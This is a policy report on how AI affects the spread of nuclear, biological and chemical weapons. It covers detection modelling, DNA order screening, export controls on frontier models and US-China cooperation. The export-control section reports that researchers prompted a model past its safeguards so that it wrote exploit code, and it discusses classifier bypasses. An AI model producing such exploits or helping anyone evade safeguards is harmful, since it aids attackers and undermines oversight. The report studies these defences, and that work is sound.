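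## What remains hard: materials, equipment and avoiding detection

A group that downloads a capable AI model still has to obtain materials and equipment, and then use them without attracting attention. A model can give advice on each step, but it cannot supply controlled materials or hide a building. These barriers are highest for nuclear weapons and lower for some chemical and biological ones.

### How the barriers differ by weapon

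For terrorists, the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is still the fissile material, which they would almost certainly have to steal or buy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Lackner and Kara (2025) think a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but that such a group might be able to build a crude device using public information. An AI model would therefore help the group most by making it easier to steal fissile material.

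Chemical weapons require ingredients and equipment that often have ordinary industrial uses. Export control lists cover many of them, but a buyer with a plausible business has a better chance of getting them than of getting fissile material. Making chemical weapons in large quantities is harder, as Aum Shinrikyo found with its sarin factory.

For some biological weapons the material barrier is lower still, because living organisms reproduce and much of the equipment is common in hospitals and universities. But *Converging Risks* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), concludes that the experimental barriers in biology remain significant even as AI lowers the informational ones. FAS thinks AI may not currently help anyone build a nuclear weapon, though it could make threats with existing nuclear weapons or materials more effective.

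Some of the experimental work is getting easier. The Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a project in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a standard protein and cut the cost of the ingredients from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running, and the task suited automation unusually well because the laboratory could repeat it thousands of times and measure each result.

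### Why one hard stage matters so much

A single barrier can limit what AI achieves, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a weapons project has five stages, each with an independent 0.5 chance of success. The chance of completing all five is 0.5 to the fifth power, or 3.1 per cent. If AI raises the chance of success at three of the stages to 0.9, the overall chance rises to 18 per cent.

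Now suppose that obtaining the material is one of the two stages AI does not help with, and that its chance of success is 0.01 instead of 0.5. The project then succeeds 0.06 per cent of the time without AI and 0.36 per cent of the time with it.

AI makes success 5.8 times as likely in both the easier and the harder project, because it multiplies the chance of success at each of three stages by 1.8 (1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 ≈ 5.8). The chance of success at the material stage is the same with or without AI, so it doesn't affect this ratio. It does affect the number of extra successes, which would be about 15 in every 100 easier projects and about one in every 330 harder ones. A claim that AI makes an attack "six times as likely" therefore means little without the starting probability.

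A small increase in probability can still matter if the consequences are severe enough. FAS treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence. In this example, the increase is 50 times smaller for the harder project, so AI would add the same expected harm in both cases if the harder weapon did 50 times as much damage.

More attempts would raise both totals. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 27 to 87 per cent for the easier project, and from 0.6 to 3.6 per cent for the harder one. AI might also lead more people to try. Doubling the number of attempts would about double the number of successes, even if AI did not improve each group's chances.

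The stages of a real project are rarely independent, because a competent group tends to be competent at most things. Suppose half of all groups have a 0.9 chance at every stage of the easier project and the other half have 0.1. The average is still 0.5 per stage, but 29.5 per cent of projects succeed, compared with 3.1 per cent if the stages were independent. If AI raises three stages to 0.9 for everybody, the success rate rises only to 29.9 per cent, because the competent groups were already good at those stages and the others still usually fail at the remaining two. Treating stages as independent can therefore make weapons look harder to produce than they are and AI look more important than it is.

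Barriers can also fail together. FAS borrows an image from safety engineering, stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident happens when the holes line up. For example, a corrupt official who can approve a purchase and warn of an inspection removes two barriers at once.

### A race between hiding and finding

For a state that can make its own material, the hardest part may be keeping the programme hidden until the weapon is ready. Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of how AI could change that. They sort technologies into two groups. Proliferation-enabling technologies make a secret programme easier to run or conceal, and include AI, simulation software, 3D printing and computer-controlled machine tools. Detection-enhancing technologies include satellites, sensors and software that searches trade records.

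Allison and Herzog give the enabling technologies a score of 20 in 2025 and the detecting technologies a score of 50. They chose these scores, which have no units, to express a general view that detectors are well ahead. The proliferators' lead is the enabling score minus the detecting score, so it starts at −30.

Companies improve the enabling technologies all the time for commercial reasons, so Allison and Herzog assume smooth growth that eventually levels off:

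enabling score after t years = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here g is the growth rate, and the ceiling of 120 stands for physical limits, such as how much material a plant can process. In the first of three versions, "Limited AI", the score at first doubles about every 36 months, and AI stops improving at roughly the level of a capable graduate student. The doubling time is 25 months in "Disruptive AI" and seven months in "Transformative AI".

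Detection improves in steps, because governments have tended to pay for better tools after a shock, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. In Allison and Herzog's ordinary case, the detecting score rises by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven, steps they compare to the introduction of environmental sampling and of routine high-resolution satellite images. They also try a "moonshot", a large early investment that adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six.

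The lead determines the chance that the world detects a secret programme:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × lead))

The 0.10 is a floor, since some chance of discovery always remains. With the scores level, the chance is 55 per cent. A ten-point lead for the proliferators cuts it to 12 per cent, and a ten-point deficit raises it to 98. The moonshot also makes the curve steeper, replacing 0.4 with 0.6. (The paper also contains a version with the opposite sign, which would make programmes easier to find as proliferators got better at hiding. It does not fit the paper's results.)

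Next comes the number of attempts. Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 a year worldwide, or ten technically advanced states with a 0.5 per cent chance each. This is close to the record if one counts only the two secret programmes that began after 1991 and later came to light, though programmes that nobody found are missing from that count. In an "opportunistic" variant, more states try as hiding gets easier:

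attempts per year = 0.05 × [1 + 3 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (lead − 40)))]

The rate can therefore rise to almost four times its starting value. The expected number of undetected attempts, R, is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of staying hidden, added up over ten years. The probability of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R). The table lists R for each scenario.

| Scenario | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, opportunistic states | Moonshot, opportunistic states |
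|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive AI | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

In the worst case, an R of 1.44 means a 76 per cent chance of at least one undetected attempt within the decade. The moonshot lowers that to 59 per cent.

### What drives the results

The detection curve is so steep that R depends almost entirely on how many years the proliferators spend in the lead. While they lead, R grows by about 0.045 a year (0.05 attempts times a 0.9 chance of staying hidden). Under ordinary detection, they take the lead after 6.3 years with Limited AI, 4.4 with Disruptive AI and 1.1 with Transformative AI. Multiplying the remaining years by 0.045 gives almost exactly the values in the first column of the table.

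This also explains why the moonshot's effect varies so much with the type of AI. With Disruptive AI, it delays the proliferators' lead until year 7.2. With Transformative AI, it delays that lead by only about four months. With Limited AI, it keeps the detectors ahead for the whole decade, but on the same formula the proliferators would overtake them about four months after the simulation ends. Because the enabling score can approach 120 and the detecting score never exceeds 82, Allison and Herzog have in effect assumed that proliferators will eventually overtake detectors unless governments keep upgrading.

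If states are opportunistic, the moonshot lowers R from 1.44 to 0.90 even against Transformative AI. It does this mostly by discouraging attempts, since R hardly changes when the number of attempts is fixed. Allison and Herzog find that when AI improves quickly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces risk more than doubling its size does, because an upgrade has little effect once proliferators have pulled far ahead.

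They conclude that better detection can contain the risk if AI progress is moderate. If progress is very fast, they would rely more on restricting the technology and on giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb, for example through security guarantees.

The growth rate is the most questionable assumption. The seven-month doubling time comes from measurements of AI, but Allison and Herzog apply it to a state's whole ability to hide a weapons programme, which does not double whenever a model can do twice as much programming, because an enrichment plant remains hard to conceal.

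They also allow only one chance to detect each attempt. A real programme takes years, which gives inspectors and spies repeated chances to find it. If a programme lasted ten years, as Pakistan's enrichment work did, and faced a 10 per cent chance of discovery each year, the overall chance of discovery would be 65 per cent. AI might shorten the programme, but over five years the chance would still be 41 per cent, well above the floor of 10 per cent.

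The calculation also leaves out technical failure. It counts an attempt that stays hidden as a success, but Libya worked on enrichment for about two decades and never came close to a weapon. R is therefore better understood as a count of hidden programmes than of new nuclear states.

When Allison and Herzog varied their settings, the strength of the opportunistic boost mattered most. Raising it from 1 to 5 more than doubled the risk. They rank the detection floor second. When proliferators are far ahead, raising the floor from 10 to 15 per cent cuts their chance of staying hidden from 90 to 85 per cent, which reduces the risk by about 6 per cent if the number of attempts stays the same. The formula therefore does not support Allison and Herzog's claim that this change would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios.

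Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to organise the problem, not as a forecast, and acknowledge that real decisions to build a bomb depend on alliances, rivalries and domestic politics. The model is useful for showing that the timing of an improvement can matter more than its size, but its percentages deserve much less confidence.

### AI for inspectors and analysts

Governments already use AI to look for weapons programmes. According to Pan and Cheng, the US National Nuclear Security Administration has used it for years to monitor adversaries' nuclear activities. Its tools are meant to find secret production of fissile material, suspicious purchases and research that could serve a weapons programme. Two American national laboratories are developing a model that looks for anomalies in data from reprocessing plants to alert IAEA inspectors to possible diversion of material. The IAEA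 also sees a use for AI in reviewing its surveillance footage.

Allison and Herzog report that the organisation monitoring nuclear tests combines several kinds of sensor data and uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. Earthquakes are common and well recorded, so this software has plenty of examples to learn from. Finding secret nuclear plants automatically in satellite images remains difficult, partly because the plants are rare and their owners disguise them.

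Among efforts to detect weapons programmes, AI may help most with screening trade. Khan's network got many goods past officials who each saw only one order. Pan and Cheng expect language models to recognise controlled items in vague descriptions, investigate buyers and compare far more transactions than people could. Toshiba already uses machine learning to match customers' names against export control lists.

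False alarms will limit AI's usefulness in detecting illicit transactions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of a million transactions are illicit, and that a program catches nine of them but also flags 1 per cent of the legitimate ones. Investigators would have to examine about 10,000 false alarms to find the nine real cases, though the program would save them from checking the other 990,000 transactions. FAS warns that opponents can corrupt the data that such systems learn from, or flood them with misleading information. AI could also remove some of the evidence by letting a weapons programme manage with a smaller staff.

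Inspectors are slower than companies to adopt new tools. Allison and Herzog write that a promising algorithm may go unused for years because of worries about sovereignty and commercial secrets, the need to validate it, or bureaucracy. They propose a joint programme of governments, inspectorates and technology companies, with prizes for AI inspection tools and regular exercises in which experts look for new routes to a weapon. Pan and Cheng want to tax AI developers according to the risk their models create and let them offset part of the bill by building tools for inspectors. Nobody yet knows how to measure that risk well enough to set the tax.

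### Guarding nuclear material

In the invented example, the 0.01 chance of obtaining material keeps the group's overall chance of success low. If AI helped the group steal material and raised the 0.01 to 0.02, the overall chance would double. Guarding the material therefore defends against AI-assisted nuclear terrorism even if the models have no safeguards.

States protect most such material with armed guards, barriers and, more recently, cyber defences. Specialists at the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 workshops, which Lackner and Kara summarise, expected AI to help mainly before an attack. Attackers would probably still have to get inside the best-protected sites. Some of the specialists doubted that the newest models added much, because older software can also search large amounts of data.

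Lackner and Kara expect most of the extra work to fall on the nuclear industry and its regulators, because developers can't control open-weight models after release and no developer knows the weaknesses of every nuclear site. They recommend tighter control of sensitive data, better checks on suppliers, and training that prepares staff for AI-written messages from people trying to recruit them. Governments may also have to reconsider how much they publish about nuclear sites, but withholding safety assessments and licensing documents would make it harder for the public to check that a plant is safe.

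Few people understand both nuclear security and frontier AI, so Lackner and Kara also propose regular private meetings between the two professions. Operators who do not know what current models can do may prepare for the wrong attack.

### Screening DNA orders

Guards are less useful in biology because many laboratories legitimately handle dangerous organisms and can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. The most developed control is for suppliers to check the customer and compare each order with known dangerous sequences before making the DNA.

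In the United States, screening of nucleic acid synthesis orders began as voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research funding, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. An executive order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that framework, and suppliers then waited a year and a half for the new rules.

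The White House issued new DNA screening rules on 5 November 2026, and they take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how they work. Anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen all but the shortest orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. These must not run any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

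But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a terrorist group is unlikely to hold a federal grant. The rules would restrict such a group only indirectly, if at all, so most of their protective value depends on suppliers choosing to screen everybody. Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Gammack, who works at a company that sells synthetic DNA, complains in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier that skips screening may win the order.

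A Senate bill from January 2026 would close much of this gap by having the Commerce Department make screening mandatory for gene synthesis providers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has a similar bill, and Congress had passed neither when NTI wrote in mid-November. Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter in favor of it, whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. AI companies also have an interest in controls on DNA, since these put part of the burden on another industry.

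American law would not bind a supplier that sells only abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to American customers.

Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on biological security, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers worldwide to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Screening by 80 per cent of suppliers would stop fewer than 80 per cent of attackers, because an attacker can look for a supplier that does not screen. So Sentinel also wants to keep it hard to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

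Screening software needs constant updating. Hindustan Times reports that a study published in *Science* in October 2025 found that some proteins redesigned by AI could get past it in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the software companies had issued fixes before the study appeared. Monrad and colleagues say that newer laboratory methods and more capable AI agents have since exposed further weaknesses. They are funding better software but accept that screening may become less reliable than they had hoped, in which case they might have to give it lower priority.

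They are therefore extending their work to contract laboratories, automated laboratories and shipments of biological material, and looking for ways to pass warnings of misuse to the police. American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. Monrad and colleagues think their 2030 goals require securing benchtop synthesisers, but they know of nobody who works on this full-time.

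## Export controls and other restrictions on frontier models

Governments can also try to limit who gets the most capable models. In June 2026 the United States briefly put two of Anthropic's models under export control, and in October China proposed controls on its own models. Both governments cited hacking, and neither was acting mainly to stop the spread of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The two cases are better evidence of whether a state can restrict a model than of whether doing so would keep weapons expertise from proliferators or terrorist groups.

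### Licences, deemed exports and is-informed letters

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular customer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for dual-use goods. An exporter looks the item up on a control list, then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If the combination requires a licence, the exporter applies for one, and BIS can refuse it or attach conditions.

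The American rules also cover re-export, in which a recipient sends the item on to another country, but they depend on the recipient's cooperation. Pakistan did not cooperate in the 1960s, when it gave China access to American fighter aircraft.

Export controls cover software and technical information as well as goods. The legal publication Lawfare explains that, under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it. A Californian company that shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on its staff needs the same licence it would need to send them to India. Published information is mostly exempt, so an American developer that posts a model's weights for anyone to download generally needs no licence.

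A general rule can take months to write, but BIS can act faster with an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for exports the general rules would otherwise allow. The requirement begins when the company gets the letter, and competitors can keep exporting similar products without a licence. These letters suit emergencies, such as a shipment that seems to be headed for a weapons programme, but outsiders may never learn what evidence the officials had.

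### The rule of January 2025

In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences to export advanced chips to much of the world and, for the first time, to export the weights of some models. The control on weights exempted open-weight models and applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold that ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) traces to a 2023 order by Biden.

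Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights, only on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States now has no export rule specifically for model weights.

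The 2025 rule would have affected companies that wanted to run a closed model in data centres abroad. It would not have deterred thieves, and it did not restrict open release, which is the most common way capable models reach people their developers do not know.

### The order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The researchers' report reached the government.

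On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees.

The reported reason for the order was that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and access its hacking ability, not nuclear proliferation. There is no report that biological or chemical weapons played any part. According to another law firm's account, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models.

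The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its product back on sale. If the results are right, though, the order did not keep this capability from foreign hackers, who could download Kimi K2.7.

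In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners, American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Fable stayed under the order until 30 June, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models. The public could use Fable again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers at CAISI, part of the department that issued the order, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extremely strong.

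Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so officials can test the models and their safeguards. It promised to report serious safeguard bypasses quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear which of these promises Commerce required. In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold quotes Lutnick as saying the two sides had worked together to "analyze and approve" Fable, a stronger role than the government had previously claimed over a commercial model.

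The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users thought the model had become worse within days of its return. The extra blocking may partly explain this, since blocked requests go to a weaker model.

### Doubts about the legal basis

Mayer Brown considers the June letter unprecedented in several ways. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a customer's use of software over the internet is not an export as long as the customer receives no technology or source code. Users of a hosted AI model never receive its weights, but the letter treated access as an export. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think BIS lacks that power now. The military-intelligence rule also concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to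 foreigners from all countries.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another possible basis for the order. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use something, so a model's individual answers might qualify if they helped a foreign user make a controlled item. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether this justifies the order, because the letter named the models without mentioning particular answers or the items they might help make.

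Rozenshtein's theory could matter more for weapons. If a hosted model gave a foreign customer unpublished instructions for making a controlled centrifuge part, the answer might be an illegal export even if access to the model was not. A developer would then have a legal reason to block such answers, in addition to its own policy. But published information is mostly exempt, and much of the information a model can give comes from published text.

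Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the order 18 days after issuing it, while the suit was still pending.

### What followed in Washington

In late June the White House asked OpenAI, without issuing an order, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI did so. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". An informal request is quicker than a licence and avoids the legal difficulties, but it works only on companies that want to stay on good terms with the government.

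In November BIS introduced a rule that requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Iran or other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop these companies from renting chips abroad that they may not import. The rule also requires licences for many chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. It might have reduced the number of servers available to the Chinese engineers who took their training data to Malaysia to use rented servers there.

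The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule may therefore slow the training of the next Chinese model, but it will do little to stop a group from running an existing one, such as GLM-5.3, on a single server.

American officials have also considered acting against Chinese models directly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", Lawfare reports, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Sanctions could keep American companies from hosting a Chinese model or paying its developer, but they could not easily stop anyone abroad from downloading it.

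### China's proposed controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the proposal would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

The draft would require a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests: at least 10^26 operations in training, at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten best. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model is thought to have met the first test, since the largest used about a fifth as many operations. Four models, including Kimi K3, meet the second. The third is vague because the draft does not name a ranking, and a model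 could qualify through its popularity or training efficiency as well as its general ability.

How a model leaves China matters as much as its capabilities. The draft and the commerce ministry's explanation treat the main routes as follows.

| How foreigners get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| They use it through a website, an app or a programming interface | No export control |
| The Chinese developer runs it on its own servers abroad | An export, but possibly with an automatic licence |
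| A foreign company receives restricted weights to run itself | A licence |
| The developer publishes new weights | An automatic licence after registration |
| They download weights that are already public | No export control |

The easiest routes for a terrorist group or a small state would thus stay open. The draft would do more to control the private sale of a whole model. It would also prohibit the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. Secret weapons research would presumably count as core data.

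The ministry's spokesperson warned that some AI technologies could threaten China and other countries if non-state actors obtained them, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The spokesperson gave the example of software that writes and disguises malicious code, which the draft would prohibit companies from exporting. But ChinaTalk thinks several of the controls mainly protect intellectual property, and notes that they would cover deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Beijing used other powers to have that purchase reversed.

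Only part of this is in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, and *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) says their registration covered open release as well as licensing. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to state television said AI companies could carry on business "as usual". Public consultation on the prohibitions and licences ended on 15 November. On 3 December, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described them as a proposal.

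Analysts had expected something stricter. In August, Webster (2026) pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people had been predicting a crackdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but open-weight releases had continued. In October, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models would probably not remain free to download.

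The proposal most closely resembles the system Cheung and Wang (2026) described that same month in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. They expected free release for basic models, a security review for frontier ones, and restriction to domestic use for the most sensitive. They also explained that Beijing would hesitate to go further because open release helps make up for China's shortage of computing power.

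Registration could still become a stronger control, because Beijing would learn which models are about to go abroad and could later stop granting licences automatically. The draft also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the final version takes effect, since it exempts anything already public.

### Customer checks and tiered access

The developer of a hosted model can decide who uses it and what each customer may ask. The June shutdown exposed a weakness in the control over who uses a model, since Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities. Better account checks would solve only part of the problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many people reach a model through an employer's internal tools or another company's product, without an account of their own. The customer Anthropic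 checks may be a software firm that knows little about its own customers. Resellers in China have exploited such gaps.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. Matthew Livelsberger, who asked ChatGPT about explosives before the Las Vegas explosion, was an American soldier, and a foreign vaccine researcher may be a legitimate customer. A check is more useful if it establishes what the customer does and for whom. The November chip rule pushes data centres towards this kind of check. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre vets its customers, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says an exporter must treat it as a warning sign if the data centre refuses to provide them.

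Tiered access gives vetted customers more than the public gets, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos to people who defend computer networks. A similar arrangement could let recognised laboratories ask biological questions that the public version refuses. But a recognised laboratory can still employ someone who would misuse that access. Bruce Ivins, the government scientist who apparently sent the anthrax letters, would have passed almost any check of his employer and qualifications.

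### Classifiers, including one for nuclear questions

Classifiers limit what a customer can get from a hosted model. Anthropic sets its hacking classifier to block many requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" annoys users, but it means that someone who finds a small gap in the safeguards may reach only harmless material. Anthropic considers Amazon's technique a bypass of this limited kind. A "universal" bypass, which would give access to a whole class of dangerous answers, is much more serious. Nobody had found one for Fable by the end of June, but Anthropic expects that someone eventually will. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to detect and study successful bypasses.

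Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to rate the severity of a bypass. It covers how much a user gains over existing tools, how many different tasks the technique works for, how little effort it takes, and how easily others could find it. A common scale might have shortened the June dispute, since Anthropic and the government disagreed mostly about how much users gained over existing tools. The scale would be harder to apply to weapons. A reviewer can run exploit code in minutes, but testing whether advice on growing a virus works could take weeks in a secure laboratory.

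In 2025 Anthropic also announced a classifier for nuclear questions, developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American warheads. The classifier is meant to separate questions about weapons from those that students, power engineers and doctors ask. The partnership partly overcomes the secrecy that makes models' nuclear abilities difficult to test, because government specialists can tell a company which kinds of question should worry it without revealing the classified answers.

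A classifier of this kind should work best against a novice who asks openly about bombs. A state programme or supplier network could be harder to catch, because much of its work is ordinary engineering and purchasing. A question about a vibrating motor or a late delivery from a machine shop need not mention anything nuclear, and Libya's technicians might have asked a model about many of their problems without typing the word "uranium". A classifier also can only catch misuse in the conversations it screens. Anthropic found that its biological filters had failed to run on contractors' conversations for eleven months.

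### Objections to controls on models

Justin Sherman's *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (2026) argues that export controls on software and data have been much less effective than controls on physical goods. The Khan network's history supports this, since governments seized its centrifuge parts but never recovered every copy of its designs.

Lawyers who defend the controls reply that export law has long covered intangible things. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the argument that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use technology the law exists to govern. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* adds that the disputes over encryption in the 1990s settled that governments can control code. These arguments address a legal objection better than Sherman's practical one,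 because a government may have authority over a file and still be unable to stop people from copying it.

The practical objection is weaker for hosted models. Anthropic was able to make Fable and Mythos unavailable worldwide within hours because it still held the only authorised copies of the weights. A customs service could not recall an exported machine tool that quickly, because it would first have to find it.

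Critics also argue that restrictions drive customers to rival suppliers. After the June order, The Executive Brief's *Anthropic told to cut off non-U.S. access* relayed advice that organisations would look at Mistral, Cohere and Chinese open models. According to its headline, open-source use rose 30 per cent in Hong Kong, but this is poor evidence because Anthropic did not offer its models there even before the order. Better evidence is that the developer of the virus researchers' platform built a fallback to a competitor's model. That case involved a safeguard, not an export order, but a customer who has lost access altogether has even more reason to switch.

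The value of restricting a model depends on how capable its rivals are. If a rival model can do the same work, the restriction costs the developer business and protects nobody. If the restricted model is several months ahead, the restriction delays wider access by about that long. Governments could use the time to repair software or improve DNA screening, so even a short delay may be worthwhile. The case for restriction is weakest where, as Anthropic claimed in June, a downloadable model already has the ability in question.

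The hardest objection to answer is that no government can recall weights once a developer has published them. The reply that old models matter less as newer ones overtake them is reasonable for hacking, because companies repair the flaws an old model can find. It is less reassuring for weapons, because a model that could help an engineer with a basic 1960s-type centrifuge, or a biologist with a known virus, would be about as useful ten years later.

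A control on weights therefore has to take effect before publication. The gap between a model's announcement and the publication of its weights was only eleven days for Kimi K3 and is planned to be two weeks for GLM-5.3. Active Site's laboratory trial took eight weeks, so a government that wanted such evidence about biological weapons would need a much longer gap, or access to the model well before its announcement.

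## Whether the United States and China can cooperate against third parties

Neither country's controls can stop people from using the other's models. Both governments would be safer if terrorists had no dangerous model from either country. But each also wants to stay ahead of the other and to have foreigners use its technology. Cooperation depends on how they weigh the shared danger against those gains, and on what each expects the other to do.

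### When an agreement would hold

A game with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose a certain kind of model would help terrorists, and each government can either let its companies publish the weights or forbid it. Once either country publishes, terrorists have the model, and each country can expect 10 units of harm. A country that publishes alone takes customers and influence worth 4 units from the other. If both publish, those gains cancel out. The table gives the American result first.

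| | China withholds | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| United States withholds | 0, 0 | −14, −6 |
| United States publishes | −6, −14 | −10, −10 |

If China withholds, the United States does better by withholding too (0 instead of −6). If China publishes, the United States does better by publishing (−10 instead of −14), because the terrorists have a model anyway. The same is true for China. The two countries can therefore get stuck publishing, although both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side mainly needs to be confident that the other will withhold.

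In this game, a government should withhold if it thinks the other is more likely to withhold than the gain divided by the harm, here 4/10, or 40 per cent. If it expects a harm of 5, it needs to be more than 80 per cent confident that the other will withhold. If it expects the harm to be smaller than the gain, it does better by publishing, regardless of what the other side does. Existing experiments do not establish the size of the harm, so better uplift studies might help an agreement as much as better diplomacy would.

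Neither country is a single actor. If ten developers could publish such a model and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten hold back is only 60 per cent.

The real gains from cooperation are also unequal. The leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models, while many Chinese companies win users by publishing their models' weights. A ban on publishing weights would hurt China more, and Beijing would probably want something in return, such as chips. But Washington kept chip controls out of its September 2026 proposal for an AI alert system, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

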